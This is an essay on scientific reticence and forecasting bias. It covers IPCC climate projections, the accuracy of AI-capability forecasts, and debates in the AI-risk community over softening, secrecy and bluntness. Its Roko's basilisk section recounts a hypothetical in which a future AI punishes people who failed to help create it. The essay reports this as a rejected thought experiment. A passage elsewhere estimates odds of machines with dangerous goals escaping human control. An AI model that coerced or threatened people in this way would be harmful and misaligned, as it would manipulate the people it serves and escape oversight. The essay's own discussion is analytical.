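After an experience like NASA's, scientists have reason to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Brysse, Oreskes and Jessica O'Reilly, who study how science works, and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer call this "erring on the side of least drama". They think it is common in science and mostly unintended.

Leaving out an extreme outcome can greatly lower an estimate of expected damage. Suppose a change in the climate could do 2, 4 or 12 units of damage, with equal probability. The expected damage is (2 + 4 + 12)/3 = 6. If the people writing a report leave out the 12 because they think the evidence for it is too thin, the average of the remaining outcomes is 3, half the original estimate, even though nothing in the report is false.

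Scientists who cautiously dropped both extremes would also report a low figure, 4, because the worst outcome is much further from the middle than the best one. A forecast that turns out too low is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the forecasters held alarming results to a stricter standard.

To find out which way climate scientists err, Brysse and colleagues collected earlier studies comparing IPCC projections with measurements. The clearest gap was in sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose 3.3 mm a year. Temperature rose 0.33 °C in the sixteen years after 1990, in the upper part of the projected range. Arctic summer sea ice retreated much faster than in any of the models used for the IPCC's 2007 report. None of the projections had allowed for greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which holds more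 than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

They found no understatement on hurricanes, where the IPCC had made slightly stronger claims than a later group of ten experts whose opinions varied widely. The sea-level studies are also less independent than they look, because two of the main ones used much of the same data.

### The contrary evidence

Brysse and colleagues report one clear exception to their own argument. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred. If scientists always leaned towards the undramatic, these first projections should have been too low as well. Critics could also suggest that the IPCC became timid after this early overestimate, although Brysse and colleagues offer no evidence of that.

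Later checks have been more favourable to the forecasters. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, published in August 2025, the IPCC's 1996 report projected a rise of almost 8 cm over the next thirty years, and about 9 cm occurred. But the report underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets, the most dangerous part of the rise, by more than 2 cm. Its estimates of the other contributions must therefore have been about a centimetre too high in total, which partly offset the error.

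*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, reports that four of the others projected too much warming and three too little. Some of the misses came from wrong guesses about future greenhouse gas emissions, and when the paper corrected for those, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming. These figures show no sign of least-drama bias.

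*How well have CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 future climate projections portrayed the recently observed warming* found that three newer generations of models erred slightly in the other direction. Up to 2020, their projections for land were between 0.06 °C and 0.20 °C cooler than the measurements. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found errors in both directions, though the projections tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from added water, such as melted ice.

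Together, these checks give little support to the charge that climate scientists routinely exaggerate, but they don't show a general habit of understatement either. The case for least-drama bias is strongest for the ice sheets, which were also the part of the climate scientists understood least.

### The ice sheet that the IPCC left out

The West Antarctic ice sheet would raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres if it disintegrated, which would take between a few centuries and a few thousand years. By the time the IPCC was writing its 2007 report, parts of the ice sheet were changing much faster than models had predicted. The report's writers no longer trusted the models and had to decide what to do with them.

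For its 2007 report, the IPCC could have used ice-sheet models with a caution attached, or published several rough estimates side by side. It also considered calling its figure a probable minimum. Instead, it calculated what it could estimate well, such as the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers, and assumed that ice-sheet flow would stay roughly constant. This gave a projected sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Within a few years, individual scientists had published estimates as high as 2 metres.

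Several of the authors told Brysse and colleagues, with some justification, that this was the best judgement possible at the time. The alternative methods were new, and most had not yet been peer reviewed. The glaciologist Richard Alley, one of the lead authors, said that people had pressed them to extrapolate, "but we dug our heels in". The report also stated plainly what it had omitted. But many people took the range for a forecast of the whole rise, and newspapers reported that scientists had reduced their predictions. This is the example of 2, 4 and 12 in practice. Calling the figure a minimum would have misled fewer people and required no new science.

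### Why scientists might hold back

The most obvious explanation for climate scientists' restraint is fear of attack. After the IPCC's 1995 report attributed global warming to human activity, the fossil fuel industry vilified Ben Santer, the scientist who had led the relevant chapter. The ozone chemist Neil Harris thought this had made later authors more cautious.

Brysse and colleagues think outside pressure only partly explains scientists' restraint, because scientists also show it when no industry is watching. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, and one recommended looking for causes among phenomena "comparatively familiar to our experience". Brysse and colleagues conclude that scientists' own values also contribute. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, so a dramatic conclusion feels unprofessional to them before anyone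 has checked it. Statistical convention also encourages restraint, since the usual tests guard much more carefully against seeing an effect that isn't there than against missing a real one. Groups may hold back more than individuals because they have to agree on a text.

In the dinosaur example, geologists resisted a theory now known to be good, but the same habit must have kept them from accepting many bad ones. Brysse and colleagues do not count those, which makes the example weaker than it looks. They accept that the burden of proof protects science from fads, and their complaint is about cases where delay does harm.

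The best evidence of restraint is testimony about what scientists privately believed, since ignorance can't explain a gap between what they believed and what they published. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses had been worse than the published figures. Harris said that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. These are two people's recollections, and neither described a measured difference. Deliberate understatement of this kind also raises a question of honesty that unconscious bias does not.

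### Hansen and the glaciologists

Oppenheimer and his co-authors were developing an idea from the NASA climate modeller James Hansen. In a lawsuit by car manufacturers against California, Hansen said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer asked for a glaciologist who publicly agreed, and said, "Name one!" In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), Hansen admits that he had no name ready, although glaciologists had expressed deep concern to him in conversations and emails.

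In 1978 John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist were treated as more authoritative, although nobody yet knew who was right, and he thought they also did better at getting research money. He called this suspected pattern the "John Mercer effect". After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised the paper by name.

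This describes a reputation penalty for one side of an open question, though Hansen conceded that he could not prove the penalty existed. His belief that colleagues secretly agreed with him also warrants some caution. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, a later survey of IPCC authors, found that those who expected unusually high or low temperatures wrongly assumed their view was typical.

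Hansen then supposed that melting ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this contribution would double every decade. By 2095 the total would be 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 cm, or about 5 metres. He couldn't prove that ten years was the right doubling time, but he was confident that it gave a far better estimate than assuming a linear increase.

Such a curve is hard to test early because it barely rises at first. Only 3 cm of the 5 metres would have arrived by 2025, and half of it comes in the final decade. By the time the data confirmed the curve, it would be too late to act, but its supporters could also defend it for decades with very little evidence. In a 2008 reply on the climate science website RealClimate, researchers seeking an upper limit for the rise took a sensible middle position. They thought it reasonable to consider very high rates, but wrong to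 present this "hypothesis" as an established theory before anyone had tested it.

In places Hansen went further, calling a disastrous sea level rise of several metres "a near certainty" on the timescale of a century if emissions continued as usual. His evidence from the distant past made such a rise a serious possibility, but to call it nearly certain he needed better support than a doubling time he had chosen for illustration. He may well have been right about his colleagues' reticence and still have overstated the danger.

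### Schneider's double bind

Critics who say that climate scientists exaggerate on purpose usually cite a remark the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider made in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. They quote him as saying that scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts".

Schneider did say this, as part of a longer passage that he reprinted in 1996. He begins with scientists' duty to tell the whole truth, including all the doubts. He then says that scientists are also people who want to prevent a disaster, which requires public support and therefore media coverage. The lines about scary scenarios describe what getting that coverage requires. Schneider called the conflict a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist must find a balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

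His critics nearly always left out that last sentence. The economist Julian Simon went further and printed a version in which Schneider advised scientists to consider "stretching the truth". Simon later told the editor that these words were wrong, though Schneider complained that the corrected quotation was still out of context.

The full passage doesn't defend exaggeration, but it doesn't explain how to be both effective and honest in a thirty-second television interview. Schneider's answer was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up each short statement with articles and books that include the caveats. He also wanted scientists to separate the scientific questions of "what can happen" and "what are the odds" from the question of "what to do", which depends on values. This is good advice, though it mostly helps people who read beyond the interview.

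### The debate in 2025

The argument was still going in March 2025, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published David Spratt's essay *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?* (2025), whose title takes up Hansen's phrase "scientific reticence" eighteen years on. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* describes the IPCC's reports as so large that they are "inevitably conservative", partly because an underestimate harms a scientist's reputation less than an overestimate does.

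In May 2025, *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* pointed to a warm period about 129,000 to 116,000 years ago, when the world was 0.5 to 1.5 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times and the sea was probably several metres higher than it is now. Three months later, Tulane researchers reported their favourable check of the 1996 projections.

These findings are compatible. Planners can learn little about a possible later collapse from a good forecast of the first 9 cm, and they can't infer the sea level in 2100 from its height during a period that lasted thousands of years. According to the Tulane account, current projections do consider a catastrophic collapse of ice sheets this century, as an uncertain and unlikely possibility, so scientists can now debate its probability.

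### Bold and guarded forecasts about AI

Early forecasts suggest that AI researchers overstated how fast their machines would improve, even if restraint led climate scientists to understate the danger from ice. I. J. Good, who first proposed the intelligence explosion, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the century. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010. Both forecasts appear in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website that lists only failed or unsettled forecasts and so can't show how often bold ones succeed. Good also stated only a probability, so a single miss can't refute his forecast.

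Such failures gave later researchers a respectable reason to be cautious. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) sides with those who fear AI, but it credits early sceptics with improving the field's research by questioning the optimists.

The existential risk community's own forecasts varied. Yudkowsky predicted runaway computer speeds in a 1996 essay, but by 2010 he refused to give any date for human-level AI, so events could hardly prove him wrong. Some cautious forecasts were more specific and held up well. None of the AAAI Fellows who answered Etzioni's 2016 survey expected superintelligence within ten years, and ten years later no machine outperforms people at practically everything.

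Cautious forecasts about particular skills have done much worse. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares two surveys of machine learning researchers. Respondents in 2016 gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2059, but by 2019 the date had moved 25 years earlier, to 2034.

In October 2026 Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own:

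| Subject | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
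| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) made the largest underestimates. AI experts did better, and only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate slightly. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the one in the last row by the end of 2027.

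Other scorers qualify this picture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close, and almost exact on FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%). The one large miss was on a test of hacking skill, where forecasters were 20 points too low. Bold public predictions often went too far. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the "loudest" claims, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as misses, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked their own scenario of extremely rapid progress and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had described, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

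Todd's results are also less independent than a list of misses suggests. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low. He scored forecasts for one surprising period, and forecasters may do better or worse in the next.

### How much restraint explains

Ordinary mistakes, which forecasters can make even with no reputation at stake, can account for much of the error. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate that doubling a test score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as doubling it from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% in a year and assumes it will keep gaining two points a year will expect 10% after three more years. If the score keeps doubling every year, it will reach 32%.

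He also could not tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Those guesses were reasonable but too low, because the faster trend continued.

A tournament held in 2022 offers a better test, because the same people forecast several subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. On four tests of AI, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But both groups expected too much progress in green technology. Superforecasters predicted that clean hydrogen would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts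 predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

The forecasters expected too little progress in AI and too much in hydrogen, perhaps because people expect most technologies to advance at a moderate pace. Least-drama bias could also explain this pattern, since AI is the frightening technology and hydrogen the helpful one, but the first explanation is simpler and fits the superforecasters better. Superforecasters earn their standing by being accurate and had less to fear from a dramatic answer than an AI researcher speaking to colleagues, yet they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

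People can easily invent motives for a wrong forecast afterwards. The discussion under Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* concerns an estimate of AI's arrival that proved too slow. One reader had once suspected that forecasters predicted AI too early because they hoped to live to see it, but now suspected the opposite bias. Another reader called this kind of speculation "easy to justify mentally, but also actively misleading".

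Restraint probably explains only a small part of the error in surveys and tournaments. It may explain more of what researchers said in public, since Karnofsky had heard that they feared seeming unserious. To measure this, someone would have needed to ask the same researchers for both a private and a public estimate, as Shanklin did informally with climate scientists. Nobody seems to have done this for AI before 2015.

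### Capability is not catastrophe

Events have favoured people who took the prospect of rapid progress seriously, as supporters of the early community can point out. But a forecast of what machines can do is only one step in the argument that they might destroy humanity.

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that very capable machines arrive by some date, a 20% chance that such machines would have dangerous goals, and a 50% chance that people would then fail to stop them. The chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. If the machines arrive, it doubles to 10%. For a sceptic who puts the chance of dangerous goals at 2%, it rises from 0.5% to 1%. Both should be more worried than before, but they still disagree by a factor of ten, and the arrival of the machines hasn't shown which of them is right. Rapid progress might also leave less time for precautions, which would raise the chances of dangerous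 goals and of failing to stop the machines, but mathematics test scores can't measure that effect.

The tournament's results are consistent with this. Participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the long-run risks to humanity, so knowing who had been right about AI's test scores did not help to identify whose beliefs about those risks to trust. Only 38 of the 172 questions had answers by then, and later answers may be more informative.

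Todd's review also shows that most calm forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Knowing what a machine can do is evidently a poor guide to how quickly it will change the world outside the laboratory.

Warnings of catastrophe are much harder to score. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, includes a statement by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. No event at the end of those two years could settle whether he was right, because the world might look normal whether or not the last chance to decide had passed.

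People who worry about AI also have their own bias to watch for. Many of them entered the field because they already thought the danger was serious, and people looking for signs of danger may see them in harmless behaviour. In the survey of 2012 and 2013, the people who had travelled to Oxford to discuss general AI were far more worried than the most-cited AI authors. The Oxford group may have understood the problem better, or they may have gone because they were already worried, and colleagues who share that worry are badly placed to judge which explanation is right.

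## Saying less than one believes: the cost in openness

According to Jonathan Shanklin, climate scientists' best guesses were often worse than the figures the IPCC published. Members of the existential risk community also sometimes said less than they believed. Some feared ridicule, and others feared helping somebody build a dangerous machine.

### Five ways of holding back

People tend to run several kinds of reticence together, although they differ in motive and in what the listener ends up believing.

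The mildest way to say less than one believes is to choose what to stress. The speaker says some things they believe, leaves others for later, and answers if asked. The hosts of the Puerto Rico conference did this by scheduling law and jobs for the first day and superintelligence for the second. The guest biography that named Oxford, Google and Intel but not the Singularity Institute is a borderline case, because readers could not have known there was anything to ask about.

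Softening means presenting a milder claim or a smaller worry than the one the speaker holds. Unlike least-drama bias, it is deliberate. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone is softening when they tell a senator only that it might help terrorists. It is less clear whether they are softening when they support a law that only makes AI companies file safety reports, because a request isn't a statement of belief, and campaigners often ask for what they think they can get.

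Self-censorship means keeping quiet to protect oneself, as AI researchers reportedly did when they avoided the subject for fear of seeming unserious. NASA decided to issue no more warnings about the Arctic ozone layer until it had "a complete story." That may have been self-censorship, since critics had just mocked the agency, but scientists also ordinarily wait for more evidence.

Secrecy to prevent harm protects other people, as when a biologist leaves the recipe for a deadlier virus out of a paper. In 2011 the Singularity Institute was reluctant to publish useful AI techniques, in case they helped somebody build a dangerous machine. The Institute's case is borderline because, by not publishing, it also avoided a test of its ability that it might have failed.

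Deception means trying to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. A charity that collected money for mosquito nets and spent it on AI research would be deceiving its donors. An introduction to a charitable movement is a borderline case if it uses only examples about poverty and its writer gives only to AI research. Every sentence may be true, but many readers will misjudge what the writer thinks is most important.

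People's own accounts of their motives are the natural place to start, but they are not conclusive, because protecting others sounds like a better motive than avoiding embarrassment.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that Yudkowsky soon deleted. The argument grew out of a puzzle about cooperation. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $10 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so under standard decision theory each player should defect. This holds even against an exact copy of oneself, who is bound to make the same choice, although two copies who cooperated would get $10 each instead of $1. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory that accounts for the link between the copies' choices,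 and under it they can cooperate.

Roko thought a similar connection could hold between a person today and an AI that did not exist yet. If people could predict that the AI would punish anyone who had failed to help create it, they would have a reason to help now, and the AI would have a reason to carry out the punishment. Roko suggested that even a benevolent AI might punish people who knew about existential risks but did not give all their spare income to reducing them. The threat would work best on people who had thought about it, so reading the post supposedly put readers in danger. This is why people call the idea a "basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Roko meant it as an argument against building the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind.

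Other users rejected the argument, pointing out that once the AI existed, torturing people for their past decisions would use up resources and gain it nothing. But Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in an angry comment, partly in capital letters, then deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. *Roko's Basilisk*, the community's encyclopedia entry, reprints the comment. It gives two reasons for the ban. One was to spare people nightmares, which Roko said somebody at the Singularity Institute had already had. The other was to avoid giving future superintelligences a motive for blackmail, although Yudkowsky doubted that anyone foolish enough to attract such blackmail knew enough to do it.

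Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's version was right but feared that some unknown variant might work. He considered the probability that the idea was true "irrelevant" because nobody could benefit from reading about it.

This is the inductive risk rule with the harm of a false alarm set to zero, so any probability above zero justifies treating the danger as real.

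But this false alarm did harm. The ban attracted attention, and since LessWrong's users could not discuss the argument there, an outside website, RationalWiki, was the main source on it for several years. RationalWiki's editors inferred from the ban that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and misread the argument as an attempt to frighten people into donating. In 2014 Slate ran an article calling it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". According to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, it also led to the couple's relationship.

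The LessWrong post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* puts much of the blame for these misreadings on the site's moderation. In another LessWrong discussion, *Today's xkcd*, a user thought Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki when he had censored the subject himself.

Yudkowsky said he wanted to protect readers, and there is little reason in the record to doubt him. He probably would not have shouted at Roko in public if he had been worried about the site's image. The site carried no advertising and the publicity was bad, which counts against one commenter's suspicion that it was a publicity stunt.

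The episode doesn't show that suppression always fails. Another commenter pointed out that nobody hears about successful censorship, and that moderators of a Reddit forum on technology had automatically removed posts about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky's ban was conspicuous, and people had already read the post. Bostrom wrote in his paper on information hazards that in many cases "the best response is no response".

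### Weirdness points

The best-known advice about saying less came from Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford), a member of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (2014), he argued that people take odd opinions less seriously, and that one odd opinion makes a person's other opinions seem odd too. He thought someone who urges friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, sign up for cryonics and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance, and would do better to choose one of these causes.

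He also told readers to look conventional and to prefer "normal" policies that were almost as good as the radical ones. He suggested that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, might leave AI risk to MIRI and not talk about it much. *Weirdness points*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, describes similar earlier advice from Robin Hanson to conform in most ways and rebel in a few, and compares it to having an "idiosyncrasy budget".

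Wildeford was open that his motive was reputation, as a means of persuading people. Most of his advice is about what to stress. His suggestion about policies comes closer to softening one's view, unless the advocate says that they would prefer something stronger. He did not tell anyone to lie, and he warned that his evidence was not very strong.

Some readers took Wildeford's advice about weirdness points further than he meant. One had always seemed odd to other people, and had taken comfort in having personal goals that had nothing to do with being liked. After reading the post, this person felt that "every weird thing I did actively made the world worse". In 2022 Wildeford wrote that people had taken the post more seriously than he wanted, and that he was unsure whether it had done more good than harm. He thought the movement had by then gained enough credibility that it could be weird.

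### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gives several reasons, only some of which concern danger.

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how a powerful AI could be safe, and it could not predict what else the answers might make possible. The update compares two branches of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it could not speed up AI. The people who invented programs that recognise a cat in a photograph relied on probability theory, although the theory cannot do this by itself. MIRI ought to spread its ideas widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but if they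 were more like probability theory, publishing them might help somebody build a dangerous machine.

The other reasons were practical. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and few outsiders seemed to get much from them. MIRI's researchers also reported that they thought more freely in closed retreats. In public work, they had been shying away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered. This falls between self-censorship and secrecy, because they were avoiding ideas even in their own thinking to protect other people.

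Reputation played an unusual part in the decision, because the policy gave staff some relief from managing their credibility. MIRI had noticed how much mental effort went into thinking about how research would look to others, and it encouraged its staff to worry less about being persuasive.

MIRI admitted that its secrecy policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems, and called this "a real cost". The evidence for the policy's benefits was mostly what MIRI's own researchers said about their thinking. By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy work and public outreach, a change that a commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* had long hoped for. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm, because most of the relevant evidence is in work that MIRI kept private.

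### The case for softening

People who defend softening start from the claim that listeners reject ideas far from their own. This is clearly true to some extent. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that an argument has to begin with what the audience already accepts, or the audience will think the speaker is crazy. But this is a reason to explain more of the steps, and it doesn't require changing the conclusion. Some listeners are also more open to unfamiliar ideas than others. One critic of Wildeford's post named Rees, Tallinn and Musk among the movement's most valuable supporters, and thought such people would listen only to someone who held at least a few unorthodox ideas.

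Defenders of softening also assume that a speaker who has been dismissed once will find it harder to get another hearing. Social psychologists call a similar idea "idiosyncrasy credits". The supply of credit isn't fixed, however, and Wildeford agreed that people with famous achievements can get away with being odder. Saving up credit by expressing only conventional opinions may not work either. One blogger imagined an advocate who did this and then published a passionate essay on the suffering of insects, and expected readers to conclude that the writer had suddenly gone mad.

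Finally, softening is supposed to work because small steps lead to larger ones. Someone who gives a little to charity this year may later agree to give a tenth of their income. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. But Wildeford's post also recommends the opposite, asking for something large and then settling for less, which favours people who start boldly.

The case for softening a proposal is much stronger if a weak law can lead to a strong one later. Suppose, as an invented example, that a campaigner values a strong AI law at 10 and a weak one at 2. A proposal for the strong law has a 10% chance of passing, and a proposal for the weak law has a 60% chance. The strong proposal is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the weak one 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so softening is slightly better. If passing the weak law also created a 20% chance of later replacing it with the strong law, a gain of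 8, the weak proposal would be worth 0.6 × (2 + 0.2 × 8) = 2.16, more than twice as much as the strong one.

But a weak law might instead convince politicians that they had dealt with the problem. Suppose they have a 10% chance of passing the strong law later if the first proposal fails, and no chance if the weak law passes. The strong proposal is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, and the weak one 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.6, so the campaigner should ask for the strong law.

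### Soares's argument for courage

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks softening the message usually fails. He gave his reasons in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), shortly before he and Yudkowsky published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By courage he means naming the problem that actually worries the speaker, which can be done politely. His examples include telling someone, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death."

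Soares thinks people notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat it as shameful too. He also thinks modest proposals make extreme fears look insincere, because someone who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual paperwork. He suspects some politicians are already more worried than the people advising them.

His example is a dinner in late 2024 with an elected official, where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and described a superintelligence wiping out humanity, which the official thought could start in as little as three years.

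The story involves only one official, and Soares says that he cannot share all the details of such dinners. People have told him that politicians may just be saying what their supporters want to hear. In the comments on the post, a critic, Buck, argued that the story showed which worries officials respond well to, but not how to express them. The story does show that the other guests had misjudged the official.

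Soares also had a long disagreement with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that, by Soares's account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include regulations strong enough to prevent it. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it.

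The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have passed, while Soares thought it had been too mild for anyone to see what it was about. Senator Ted Cruz warned that regulation would put America behind China, and J. D. Vance said it would protect large technology companies from new competitors. Soares took these remarks as evidence that politicians saw an ordinary dispute about an ordinary industry. He accepted that the veto did not show which of them was right, because each could fit it to what they already believed.

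Buck asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. AI companies and investors had lobbied against it, and they would have had even more reason to oppose a stronger version. Soares replied that he remembered telling the drafters his version was less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he admitted this might be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, the two sides were partly arguing about different goals. A drafter who wants a law this year can reasonably reject advice meant to change what politicians think over several years.

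Another commenter pointed out that an honest person with moderate views, who puts the chance of disaster at about 25%, may think that a badly designed campaign to stop AI would make things worse. The commenter compared such campaigners to Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. When people with moderate views qualify their answers, the qualifications are part of what they believe and don't soften it. Soares worried that such people forget to say the part they are sure of, which is that companies are being reckless. Buck doubted that this happens very often.

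### How strong the evidence is

Soares's main new evidence was how people responded when asked to endorse the book, which does not soften its message. He thought he and Yudkowsky had approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also did well with people they reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. Famous people they wrote to without an introduction seldom replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment.

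Five out of seven is encouraging but weak evidence. The seven were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Soares tried to keep a table of everyone he and Yudkowsky had asked, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can work out an overall rate.

Some endorsers thought mainly that the subject deserved discussion, which a reader can believe without agreeing with the book's title. There was also no milder version of the book to compare it with, so the endorsements don't show whether people liked the bluntness or would have welcomed any clear book on the subject.

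Some elected officials praised the book in private, but when Soares wrote, no member of Congress had been willing to do so in public. This suggests that he was right about what some politicians believe, and that his friend was right that saying it openly can hurt the speaker.

The friend told Soares that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" the friend's picture of what people in Washington would accept, but added that success in 2025 did not mean the same approach would have worked in 2023, when AI was less capable. Buck thought that improvements in AI explained almost all the change in Washington. Soares disagreed, partly because congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023.

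A commenter who had spent about a year at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, had tested softening the message more directly. The plan was to recruit people who disliked AI for other reasons, in the expectation that they would come to worry about extinction, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI art shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. PauseAI may have run these campaigns badly, but the results count against the assumption that it is always easier to persuade people of milder worries.

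Another commenter cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 12% disagreed. The word "extinction" evidently does not put most people off. But agreeing with that statement is much easier than accepting that everyone will probably die, so the survey doesn't show how blunt a speaker should be. To find out, somebody would have to randomly assign officials to hear a mild warning or a blunt one, then check months later what each group believed and voted for.

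### What other people lose

Even if softening works for the speaker, it may harm other people, who can't check reasons they aren't given. A senator who hears only that AI might help terrorists can ask experts whether that is true. If it isn't, the senator will reasonably lose interest without having considered the argument that convinced the speaker. If it is, the senator may support a law against terrorism that does nothing about superintelligence. The speaker also loses the chance that the senator's staff would find a mistake in the real argument.

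Softening and self-censorship also mislead researchers about what their colleagues believe. Suppose 60 out of 100 researchers are privately worried about AI but only 15 of them say so. If their colleagues assume that those who stay silent aren't worried, they will think that 15% of the field is worried rather than 60%. A researcher who will speak up only if a third of the field agrees will then stay quiet, even though almost twice that many do.

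The effects are worse if everyone follows the advice about weirdness points. *Socially optimal weirdness*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical case in which each person thinks hard about one subject and takes the most common view on all the others. If people spread themselves evenly over a hundred subjects, only 1% of the opinions on each subject come from people who have thought hard about it. The other 99% copy the majority view, so that view will almost never change.

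Secrecy to prevent harm has some of the same drawbacks, but it makes the people who go without the information safer if the danger is real. Softening gives them a comparable benefit only if the campaign succeeds and its aims are good, and they are in a poor position to judge those aims.

### Effective altruism's two messages

The largest accusation of this kind concerns effective altruism, which shared many leaders and ideas with the existential risk community. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that the movement had two messages from the beginning. It talked to the public about donating to proven charities for the world's poor, while its most committed members were mainly concerned with AI and existential risk.

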